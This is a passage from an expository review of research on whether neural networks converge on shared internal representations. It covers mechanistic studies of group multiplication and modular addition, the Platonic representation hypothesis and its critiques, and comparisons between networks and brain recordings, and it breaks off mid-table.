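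Most groups have several basic matrix representations that cannot be split into smaller ones, and a network can use any selection of them. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used this method. They then trained 50 networks on *S*₅ that differed only in their seed. Most used two of the six non-trivial matrix representations, usually the one-dimensional "sign" (which records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps) and a four-dimensional one, but some used different ones or more than two. None used the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than simpler networks without attention, despite having more weights.

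This led Chughtai and colleagues to split the universality hypothesis into strong and weak versions. Their results supported the weak version, since every network seemed to follow the same principle, and counted against the strong one, since the details depended on the random seed. This variation is also harder to dismiss than differences in frequency on a 113-hour clock, because the matrix representations of *S*₅ have different sizes, so no relabelling of the shuffles makes them all interchangeable.

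Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on shuffles of five and six objects and found a different algorithm. For example, suppose we want to know whether doing two shuffles in a row moves the object in place 1 to place 5. If the first shuffle moves that object to place *m*, and the second moves whatever is in place *n* to place 5, the answer is yes exactly when *m* = *n*. A neuron can test this with addition alone. It assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible places, then adds the value for *m* to the negative of the value for *n*. The sum is zero only if the places match.

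The shuffles of five objects that move object 1 to place 5 form a coset, which is a subgroup shifted by one fixed element. The subgroup here is the set of shuffles that leave one particular object in place. There are 25 such cosets, one for each pair of starting and final places, and knowing which of them a shuffle belongs to identifies it uniquely among the 120. A ReLU unit also outputs zero when the difference is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed.

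Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five objects and 100 on shuffles of six. In over 99% of the neurons, activations varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across all shuffles, and in most neurons they were almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that did not fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. If the neurons do compute with cosets, replacing every ReLU with an absolute value should improve the networks, because one absolute value neuron can compute what would otherwise take two ReLU neurons. The replacement reduced their average error measure from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

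Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task as Chughtai and colleagues. They argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits cosets, because a function that is constant on cosets automatically looks concentrated on a few matrix representations. They found no matrices in the weights apart from the one-dimensional sign. They also found that a circuit built on the same subgroup showed up under different matrix representations in different runs. Chughtai and colleagues' description would count these as different circuits although they behave identically, so some of the variation between seeds may come from the description rather than from the networks.

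In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both accounts were incomplete. In the networks they examined, the neurons were organized around a small set of vectors that the matrices move onto one another. For the four-dimensional matrix representation that networks usually learn on *S*₅, this set contains five evenly spaced vectors, one per object. Each matrix rearranges the vectors in the same way that its shuffle rearranges the objects, so the matrices and the cosets describe different aspects of the same structure.

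*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations: A Case Study with Group Operations* tests its unified explanation more strictly than earlier papers tested theirs. It turns the explanation into a program that proves a lower limit on a network's accuracy without running every input. If the explanation is wrong, the limit may be too low to be useful, but it is still true. For 45% of the networks trained on the group *S*₅, the program proved an accuracy of at least 95%, three times faster than checking every input. The earlier explanations gave no useful limit. For the other 55% of these networks, the unified explanation may be incomplete or the proof too loose, so the explanation is well established for only some of them.

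### How design switches the algorithm

Zhong and colleagues showed that a network's design affects the algorithm it learns even for modular addition. They compared an ordinary one-layer Transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to weight all positions equally. The fixed version can only add the two numbers' embeddings before passing on the sum.

Two tests distinguish the algorithms. The first, gradient symmetry, measures whether a small change to the point for *a* affects the scores in the same way as the same change to the point for *b*. In a pizza network it should, because only the sum of the points matters. Gradient symmetry was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the ordinary one. The second test, distance irrelevance, measures how little the score of the right answer depends on the gap between *a* and *b*. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary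 attention, again as the two algorithms predict. The pizza formula also explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's output on each circle, while the clock formula explained only 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. Networks with weak attention used the pizza method and networks with strong attention used the clock method. The change between methods was sharp, and it came at a higher attention strength in wider networks. They suggested that extra width helps attention, which multiplies, less than it helps the layers that add. All these networks solved the task perfectly, so changing the design settings alone had changed their method.

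Many networks used neither method. Of the one-layer Transformers that reached perfect accuracy, 34% stored the numbers as points that clearly formed a circle, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve. The test for circularity required the main patterns to match pure waves almost exactly, so some of the rest may have been imperfect circles. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of the non-circular networks largely unexplained.

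### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks run the same algorithm at a more abstract level. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the number to a set of candidates, and the two sets share only one number.

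A neuron that follows a wave can narrow down the answer in a similar way. On a clock with 66 hours, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers. If a neuron is active only near the wave's peaks, its activity means that the answer has one of a few remainders after division by 6. On a clock with 67 hours, the same wave no longer lines up with the remainders, but the neuron is still active for a regularly spaced family of numbers. McCracken and colleagues call such a family an approximate coset. In their account, a network uses several frequencies, each with its own set of candidates, and only the right answer fits all of the frequencies well.

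They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network uses *m* randomly chosen frequencies on a clock with *n* hours, so that the right answer scores *m*. With probability at least ρ, it beats every other answer by more than δ*m* if

*m* > [2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

On a clock with 113 hours, a network needs four frequencies to have an even chance (ρ = 0.5) of a margin of a tenth of the top score (δ = 0.1). With 1,130 hours, it needs six. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of *n*, the number of hours. The networks that Nanda and colleagues decoded used three to five frequencies, which is in the expected range.

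The experiments covered Transformers and networks without attention, with one to four layers, on clocks with prime and composite numbers of hours. In many networks, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons' activity with fitted waves and still get every sum right. The number of frequencies a network learned grew roughly logarithmically with the size of the clock, except in networks with one hidden layer that receive the numbers as bare labels, with no trainable points for them. These learn every possible frequency, about 30 on a 60-hour clock. Adding a layer or trainable points cuts this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

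McCracken and colleagues originally expected networks to use the exact theorem wherever the number of hours has suitable factors. Networks did tend to favour frequencies that match exact remainders, but they often learned only one such frequency alongside others that match no exact remainder, so the researchers loosened the algorithm to cover both kinds. The looser algorithm describes more networks, but in less detail. They compare it to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They conjecture that networks trained on any group will use approximate cosets, but they tested only clocks and relied on Stander and colleagues' results for shuffles.

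Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that trained clock and pizza networks both have the pizza geometry in their first layer of neurons.

A pair of numbers corresponds to two points on a circle, described by the four coordinates (cos α, sin α, cos β, sin β). Since each angle can go all the way round independently, the pairs together form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two points coordinate by coordinate gives (cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β), which is twice the average in the pizza method. These sums fill a disc, which is therefore a projection of the torus. The projection loses information. For example, 8 + 2 and 1 + 7 are different points on the torus, but both are at the centre of the disc.

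Whether a layer forms a disc or a torus depends on the phases of its neurons, meaning how far each wave is shifted. Before the ReLU, a typical first-layer neuron has the value cos(α + φ) + cos(β + ψ). If the two shifts φ and ψ are equal, the value can be rewritten as

(cos α + cos β) cos φ − (sin α + sin β) sin φ

The pair of numbers affects this only through the two sums that define the disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons together preserve all four coordinates and form a torus.

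Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of one-layer networks of four designs to add on a 59-hour clock. The two Transformers from the pizza study and a network that adds the two points all formed discs, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. A network that receives the two points side by side formed a torus, with four dimensions each accounting for a similar share of the variation. They also found that the "clock" network published by Zhong and colleagues had a disc like the "pizza" one. They concluded that the pure clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

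The disc is most informative in the ordinary Transformer, the only one of the three designs that could have formed a different pattern. If the points lie on circles, a network that adds them before its first layer of neurons must form a disc, and fixed attention imposes the same addition. The claim that clock and pizza networks are the same therefore depends mainly on the ordinary Transformer. The match there is incomplete, because some neurons combine the disc pattern with the multiplied waves of the clock method.

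The size of the remaining difference depends on what researchers measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared groups of networks using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero if two distributions are identical:

| What the comparison uses | Fixed against ordinary attention | Adding against side-by-side inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Which input pair excites each neuron most | 0.03 | 0.29 |
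| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.25 |
| Gradient symmetry | 0.78 | 1.35 |

The two Transformers are nearly identical in where their neurons respond. In gradient symmetry, a measure of how the output responds to the inputs, they differ more than half as much as the two most dissimilar designs do. These figures do not fit the paper's view that the groups are nearly the same on every measure. They support the weaker conclusion that the clock and pizza labels mark the ends of a range and that ordinary Transformers are spread along it.

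Whether these networks converge thus depends on how coarsely their algorithms are described. Someone who has decoded one circular network can predict that another will probably use waves of several frequencies and combine the evidence from them. They would need to know the other network's design to predict whether it will form a disc or a torus, or use four frequencies or thirty. Which frequencies it will use depends largely on the random seed. A coarse description can also hide real differences, since a network reduced to one pizza circle fails on sums that a clock circle gets right.

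### Other tasks and a larger model

Multiplication on a clock face seemed for a time to need a different algorithm from addition, because networks that learned it appeared to use every frequency instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers' use of an analysis suited to addition. On a seven-hour clock, every number except 0 is a power of 3: the powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. This matches the direct calculation, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 after division by 7. Multiplying the nonzero numbers is therefore equivalent to adding on a six-hour clock. When the researchers reordered the numbers by their exponents, the network's stored points again consisted of a few waves, and its neurons fell into groups by frequency. The two tasks shared an algorithm, which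 became visible only when the numbers were described in a suitable way.

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) extends the shuffling experiments of Stander and colleagues with three more functions, such as doing a shuffle, then another, then undoing the first. The group and the network stay the same, so it is easier to see what the function contributes. The paper's subtitle, "Computing the Destination Before Training", describes a harder goal than decoding trained networks. A method that reliably predicted the outcome of training would be better evidence that the task determines the solution than a match found afterwards, although the prediction might still depend on the network's design and the penalty as well as the task.

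Evidence from a larger model suggests that the narrow task does not determine the algorithm. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August, the eighth month, which amounts to 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The model reuses its base-10 mechanism for adding ordinary numbers instead of having separate mechanisms for months, weekdays and hours. A small network trained only on sums on one clock has no such mechanism to reuse. The two systems compute the same function, and the difference in method probably reflects everything else the language model has learned to do.

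## Comparing models of images with models of text

Two language models can resemble each other because they learned from the same web pages, and two image classifiers because they learned from the same photographs. A model trained only on images and a model trained only on text share no training examples, so it is harder to attribute any similarity between them to shared data. Their data could still explain it, because people photograph and write about much the same things. Even so, this comparison is the best-known evidence for the argument from convergence, and researchers have retested it more than any other.

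### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues treat the world as a series of events, each of which people can record in different ways, such as in a photograph or a sentence. On their account, a model that learns enough from either kind of record comes to represent the events themselves, including which ones tend to occur together. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the objects outside only by their shadows on the wall.

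To compare two models, researchers normally give both the same inputs, which is impossible if one takes pixels and the other takes words. Huh and colleagues instead used 1,024 images from Wikipedia, each with its caption. They ran the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model, then calculated the neighbour score with ten neighbours, counting an image and its caption as the same item. They reported the score of the best-matching pair of layers.

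The better a language model predicted web text, the more similar it was to the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models were also more similar to the language models. Language models that were more similar to the vision model DINOv2 did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The highest similarity score was about 0.16, compared with 0.01 expected by chance. A score of 0.16 means that an average image and its caption shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours.

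The amount of detail in the captions also mattered. Huh and colleagues took images with very detailed descriptions and had a language model shorten the descriptions to various lengths. The longer the descriptions, the more similar the representations in the image and text models were.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compares representations of colour, following earlier work by Abdou and colleagues. It derives the distances between colours first from how often they occur near each other in images, and then from language models trained only on text. Both arrangements roughly match the layout of colours in human perception.

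Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong similarity with some noise or "poor alignment with major differences left to explain". They also pointed out that some information exists in only one medium, such as what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, which no description conveys, or the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture plainly conveys. Their mathematical argument assumes that every record preserves all the information about the event, but real photographs and captions don't. They suggested that the information two records share limits how similar the models' representations can become, but didn't know whether this limit matters in practice.

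### How large 0.16 is

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparisons needed to judge the number. It applies the same score to the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, but uses newer models and adds models trained on images and captions together.

| Models compared | Neighbour score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated representations | 0.01 |
| DINOv3 (images only) and Qwen3-8B (text) | 0.14 |
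| Image and text parts of SigLIP 2, trained on captioned images | 0.08 |
| Image and text parts of CLIP, trained on captioned images | 0.20 |
| Image and text representations of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, trained on both | 0.22 |
| Two language models | about 0.5 |
| Two vision models | up to 0.54 |

Wikipedia captions are short and often describe little of what the image shows. On two collections with better captions, COCO and DOCCI, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, slightly higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2. CLIP is good at matching images with captions, so a score of 0.2 or 0.3 can still reflect a useful correspondence. But pairs of models that take the same kind of input scored about 0.5, well above any pair of separately trained vision and language models.

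Herbst and colleagues also found that the similarity appeared mainly in the later layers of both models, but the best match was never between the two final layers. The score hardly changed when they compressed the language models' activations from between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions to the 100 or so most important. The two kinds of model therefore share only a small part of what a language model represents.

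### Calibration and the Aristotelian hypothesis

Wider and deeper networks score higher on some similarity measures even when they have nothing in common, so Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with null calibration, which corrects for chance similarity. They compared each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, using the original Wikipedia images and captions.

The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 afterwards. For Procrustes distance, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are very close together showed no similarity after calibration. More capable language models were more similar to the image models in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

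Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that networks are converging to "shared local neighborhood relationships". The name refers to Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two representations with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but not the other way round. The pattern was similar for models of video and text. The neighbour score rose with the language model's size only for the two larger video models, which suggests that a weak vision model can keep the score low regardless of the language model.

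Shi and colleagues tested their objection that calibrating the highest score over all pairs of layers can erase a real trend. In four families, they measured how CKA between vision and language models changes with the size of the language model. In the table, 1 means every larger model scored higher, and −1 means every larger model scored lower.

| Language model family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
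|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

The trend held in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance level, but disappeared or reversed in the other three families. When they compared only the middle layers or only the last layers, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open". The evidence is weak on both sides because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each had only three model sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

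Before computing any score, Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activation values and then scaled each activation vector to the same length. Shi and colleagues also found that leaving out the first step reversed the trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score. Both trends, including the one that the Aristotelian hypothesis rests on, can therefore depend on how researchers treat a few unusually large values.

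### Larger collections of images

In a collection of 1,024 varied images, an image's nearest neighbours may not be very close to it. If the collection contains only two cars, a vision model and a language model will both pair them, even if the models represent cars very differently. Koepke and colleagues argue that the original experiment mostly measured this kind of agreement. With a million images, the models might reasonably choose different neighbours. The vision model might match a car with others photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption with captions about the same make.

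To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 images as the starting points but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. With DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million pairs. At that size, an image and its caption share one neighbour in about one case in twelve. For the single nearest neighbour, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicate images that the researchers had failed to remove.

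The scores of 0.35 to 0.62 for pairs of models with the same kind of input, by contrast, held up as the collections grew, so the fall for images and text is not an automatic result of having more candidates. Koepke and colleagues also ruled out several other causes. The image-text score still fell when they chose the best layers again for each collection, when they used larger models or models from other families, and when they replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words by Gemini. Smaller experiments with video and audio, on 100,000 items each, showed the same pattern.

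When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours, the score stayed roughly constant as the collection grew. The nearest 1% is about ten neighbours in a collection of 1,024, but it is 150,000 in a collection of 15 million, and 150,000 images is more like a broad category than a neighbourhood.

This is the centre of their disagreement with Gröger and colleagues, who also used ten neighbours out of 1,024 and called the result local. Koepke and colleagues think the local agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that didn't both reflect the same coarse overlap. Gröger and colleagues call a score local if it uses only the nearest neighbours instead of all the distances, whereas Koepke and colleagues reserve the word for scores that capture fine distinctions between similar items. The nearest 1% therefore meets Gröger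 and colleagues' definition but is too coarse for Koepke and colleagues'.

Shi and colleagues partly agree with each side. They point out that a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance as a collection grows, so the test becomes stricter and a lower score is "at least partly" an effect of scale. In their own experiment, as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the typical ten-neighbour score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell much more slowly between two vision models, and hardly at all between two copies of one language model with different random seeds. The change of scale explains why scores fall, but not why they fall so much faster for images and text. Two identical representations would agree at every scale, so the faster fall is evidence that the two kinds of model organise fine detail differently. Gröger and colleagues'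 finding still concerns only the nearest 1%.

Koepke and colleagues also object to pairing each image with exactly one caption. An image has many valid descriptions, and a caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits many images. They tested data with up to 11 generated captions for each image, or 12 generated images for each caption. The neighbour score fell as they added more, even for the nearest 1%. An image's nearest neighbour was now often another image made from the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour still belonged to a different image. A modified score that treats all versions of an item as one stayed stable. The drop therefore reflects a fault in the score rather than a disagreement between the models, and neighbour scores from collections with different amounts of duplication are not comparable.

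### Whether stronger models still become more similar

The convergence argument depends on similarity rising with capability, but the original trend came from models that are now old. Koepke and colleagues extended the experiment to 55 language models and fitted a line to the results for the original ones. They then tested whether the line predicted the similarity to DINOv2 of newer models that beat the strongest original, Llama-3-70B, on at least one benchmark. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, including GSM8K, the newer models' similarity had levelled off, and the line predicted it less accurately than their average did. On HellaSwag and ordinary text prediction the trend partly continued, though recent models get nearly everything right on these tests, which makes the models hard to tell apart.

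Herbst and colleagues replied in November 2026 that poor captions hide the trend. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3 and measured capability by MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation between capability and similarity was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on the detailed human-written captions of DOCCI. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so it seems to depend on how well a caption describes the image, not on the caption's length. When they measured capability by ARC, a set of science questions, the correlation was 0.73, but scores on GSM8K, a set of math problems, had no significant relationship with similarity. This is not surprising, because mathematical skill has little to do with what photographs show, but it differs from Huh and colleagues' original result for GSM8K.

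Both findings can be true. Herbst and colleagues calculated one correlation across old and new models together, and weak older models can produce a correlation even if the strongest ones have stopped becoming more similar to vision models. They also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1%, so their trend concerns the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept. Among a million items, Koepke and colleagues found the trend for the nearest 1% but not for the nearest ten.

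The similarity score may depend on how a model is trained as well as on its capability and size. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, study joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by predicting representations instead of raw data. They report that these models are more similar to vision models than language models with 70 billion parameters are.

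The measured similarity also depends on how a model is prompted. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), from the laboratory of Phillip Isola, who co-proposed the Platonic hypothesis, reports that adding a word such as "see" or "hear" to the prompt and letting a text-only model continue writing moved its representations closer to those of vision or audio models. The shift was greater in larger models. A score based on one way of extracting a language model's representations may therefore understate their similarity to a vision model's.

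That study came before the criticisms of 2026. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) describes a more direct exchange, in which Gröger and colleagues contacted the original team before publishing. Maria Brbić, the group's senior member, called the response "very constructive". Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for discussing their disagreements openly. Neither account specifies which criticisms the original team accepts.

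### Shared links and shared distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure of which items are neighbors with global measures of distance, so their experiment changed both the scale and the kind of measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates the two by using a global measure that doesn't compare distances. It builds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, which has 1,023 links for 1,024 items. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

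After calibration, the number of shared links exceeded chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally grew with model size. The researchers concluded that the models agree on structure at both local and global scales. They then weighted each shared link by how closely its lengths in the two models matched. On a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 37%, the scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their original value. When a 1% difference had the same effect, they fell to about 6%. The rise with model size also flattened. Local and global scores behaved almost identically except on the strictest settings, so agreement appears to depend more on whether link lengths are compared than on whether the comparison is local or global.

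Shi and colleagues found that the tree score is a weaker measure of global structure than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 85% of each tree and 88% of the links that two models shared. The tree score therefore mostly measures the same thing as the score for one nearest neighbour. The remaining links, which connect separate clusters, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of model pairs, but it was unclear whether the match improves with model size.

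Two models could also disagree harmlessly on distances if one stretched long distances more than short ones but kept their order. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting the most flexible order-preserving curve from one model's distances to the other's. It explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line did. Vision and language models therefore put the distances between items in different orders.

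### Translating between models

If an image model and a text model represent the same things in the same arrangement, a map should be able to translate from one to the other. Huh and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues, who joined a vision model to a language model with a single linear map and obtained good captions and answers to questions about images. As with stitching between image classifiers, a trained map can succeed by learning to convert between two different representations.

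In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) restricted the map to a rotation and tested its causal effects. For each word, they calculated the direction in a layer of a language model that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They did the same for each class in image classifiers that had never received text. They fitted a rotation between the two sets of directions on just under 600 class names, then used it to map the directions for other classes from one model to the other. Adding a language model's rotated direction for an object to a classifier's activations multiplied the odds of that class by about 20. All 437 pairs of models showed the effect in both directions.

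The effect was 20% to 23% as strong as that of the receiving model's own direction. About two-thirds of it also went to closely related classes, so the rotation transferred the general kind of object better than the specific one. The result also depended on training the classifiers with labels, which divide images into categories that people have names for. Vision models trained without labels, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, did no better on this test than models with randomised layers. The match may therefore come partly from the labels and not from what a network learns from photographs alone.

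Both of these experiments gave the map some matched examples. Translating without any is a harder test, because the method has only the shapes of the two collections of points to work from. Jha and colleagues (2025) do this between the embedding spaces of different text models. They require that a vector translated from the first space to the second and back end up where it started. Any reversible scrambling would pass this check, so they also require the translated points to be distributed like the real points of the second space. Guy Dar has since proposed a simpler version with linear maps. Success at this task suggests that text models arrange their inputs in a similar way, but these models all learn from the same kind of data.

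Schnaus and colleagues (2025) tried to match images to words without any known pairs. Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings, in this case sets of 100 object classes, and don't scale to real collections of images and text.

The earlier five-item example shows how blind matching goes wrong. Two of the 120 ways to pair the items in networks A and B gave a perfect neighbour score, better than the true pairing's 0.8. Both match A's cat with B's wolf and A's wolf with B's cat. Both networks separate animals from vehicles, so these pairings get the broad groups right but mismatch individual items within them. Larger collections provide more relationships to match, but they also contain many items that differ only in details, where image and text models agree least.

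### Broad categories and fine organisation

To find out what image and text models agree on, Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with 12 language models on the ImageNet photographs and Gemini descriptions they had already used to compare models of the same kind. They judged each result against how similar vision models are to one another, which is a realistic upper limit.

| What the score compares | Similarity of image and text models, relative to the vision-only ceiling |
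|---|---|
| Overall layout (linear CKA) | 83% to 92% |
| Distances between class averages (RSA) | about 84% |
| Order of distances within a class (RSA) | 77% to 85% |
| Order of all distances (RSA) | 51% to 58% |

Longer descriptions raised the scores at first, but the scores stopped rising at between 100 and 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can explain only part of the gap. The short Wikipedia captions in the original experiment did lower the scores. On the images from that experiment, RSA between image and text models rose from 0.48 with the shortest Gemini descriptions to 0.64 with the longest, but RSA between two language models given the same descriptions was at least 0.92.

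The table doesn't show a steady decline from coarse to fine, since the order of distances within a class scored higher, relative to its own ceiling, than the order of all distances. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also reports that the structure common to vision and language models reflects subtle distinctions that match human judgments. The shared structure therefore probably extends somewhat below the level of categories such as "dog" and "car". But a distinction that people find subtle can still be coarse compared with the differences between an image and its ten nearest neighbours among 15 million.

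Koepke and colleagues located the disagreement between image and text models by reducing each representation to its strongest patterns of variation across images and adding the others back one at a time. RSA between the two kinds of model peaked at 0.75 with only three patterns and fell to 0.55 as the rest were restored. Adding the weaker patterns brought each model steadily closer to its own full representation, so they were not noise. The fall was smaller when the researchers replaced every image with the average of its class, so much of the disagreement concerns how the models arrange images of the same class.

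## Comparing networks with brains

Engineers train vision models and language models on different data, but they use gradient descent for both, often give both the Transformer architecture, and run both on the same kinds of chips. Brains are made of living cells, their wiring comes from evolution and the individual animal's experience, and nobody has shown that they learn by gradient descent. If a network and a brain represent the same photographs in similar ways, a shared architecture, training method or type of hardware is therefore a much less likely explanation than it would be for two networks.

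### Predicting brain activity from a network

Researchers show people or monkeys a set of images, record the brain's responses, and run the same images through a network. Electrodes record single neurons or small groups of them. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head, which gives precise timing but only a rough location.

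No single unit in the network corresponds to a given voxel, so researchers look for a weighted sum of units that predicts it. If *X* holds one layer's activations, with a row for each image, and *Y* holds the recorded responses, they choose the table of weights *W* that minimizes

‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes large weights. The researchers fit *W* on some of the images and use it to predict the responses to the others. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses is the encoding score, and the approach is called linear predictivity. Recordings are noisy, so many teams divide the score by an estimate of the highest score the noise allows.

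The test measures only how well a linear map from the layer reproduces the brain region's responses, so a layer can score high and still contain much information that the region lacks. Some teams therefore also use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which needs no fitting.

### Object recognition and the order of the layers

Yamins and colleagues reported in 2014 that convolutional networks trained to recognise objects accurately predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted these responses better. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) compared how well networks and IT cortex support object recognition. According to Yamins and Nayebi, researchers have since found the same link between how well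 networks perform a task and how well they predict brain responses for films, sounds and text.

Later work found that the order of a network's layers matches the order of visual areas, with early layers best predicting V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and later layers best predicting V4 and IT. In *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues (2016) found this match in both the location and the timing of brain activity over the first few hundred milliseconds after an image appeared. A network's architecture alone made it somewhat similar to the brain, but the matching order emerged only in networks trained to categorise real objects.

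*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) reports that area V4 of the monkey brain usually matched a higher network layer than V1 did. The two areas matched the same layer if the network was untrained or had learned certain simple tasks, such as detecting edges or solving jigsaw puzzles. The order therefore depends on what the network learned to do, as the argument from convergence predicts.

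### What makes a network resemble a brain

Pretrained networks usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why one resembles the brain more than another. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch to separate three factors, and compared them with fMRI from eight people and MEG from four.

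Training made the largest difference. In the biggest version, the average encoding score across voxels was 0.03 before training, a third of the 0.09 it reached afterwards, and the best voxel scored 0.45. Size mattered much less. Among four versions trained on the same 1.7 billion images, the score rose from 0.096 to 0.107 as the number of weights grew about fiftyfold, from 21 million to 1.1 billion.

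To test the effect of the images, Raugel and colleagues trained one network design on 10 million everyday photographs, 10 million satellite images or 10 million microscope images of cells. All three made the network more similar to the brain, but the photographs did so most, even in V1, where one might have expected only simple edges to matter.

The researchers also tracked when each similarity appeared. The network came to predict activity in V1 and other early visual areas early in training, but needed far more training to predict activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Regions farther from V1 took longer to reach half their final score, with a correlation of 0.91 between distance and time. The regions that came last also tend to expand most between infancy and adulthood. However, all eight networks belong to one family with a layered design, so the study cannot show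 whether a different design or objective would produce the same sequence.

*What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models* (Conwell and colleagues, 2021) compared 72 networks with 16 regions of the human visual system. Large differences in architecture had very little effect on how well a network fit the brain data, but the training task had a clear effect. Networks trained to categorise images, or trained without labels, did relatively well. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger study by Conwell and colleagues in 2024 again found that very different architectures could be equally similar to the brain. The variety of a network's training images, its "visual diet", was the most consistent influence.

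Höfling and colleagues' own scores, which cover several networks based on the ResNet-50 architecture, illustrate the influence of the images. In the table, a score of 1 would mean that, by RSA, a network is as similar to a person's brain region as another person's region is on average. V3A is an area of the dorsal stream, one of the two main pathways leading from the early visual areas.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | V1 | V4 | V3A |
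|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in ImageNet photographs | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet photographs without labels (SimCLR) | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
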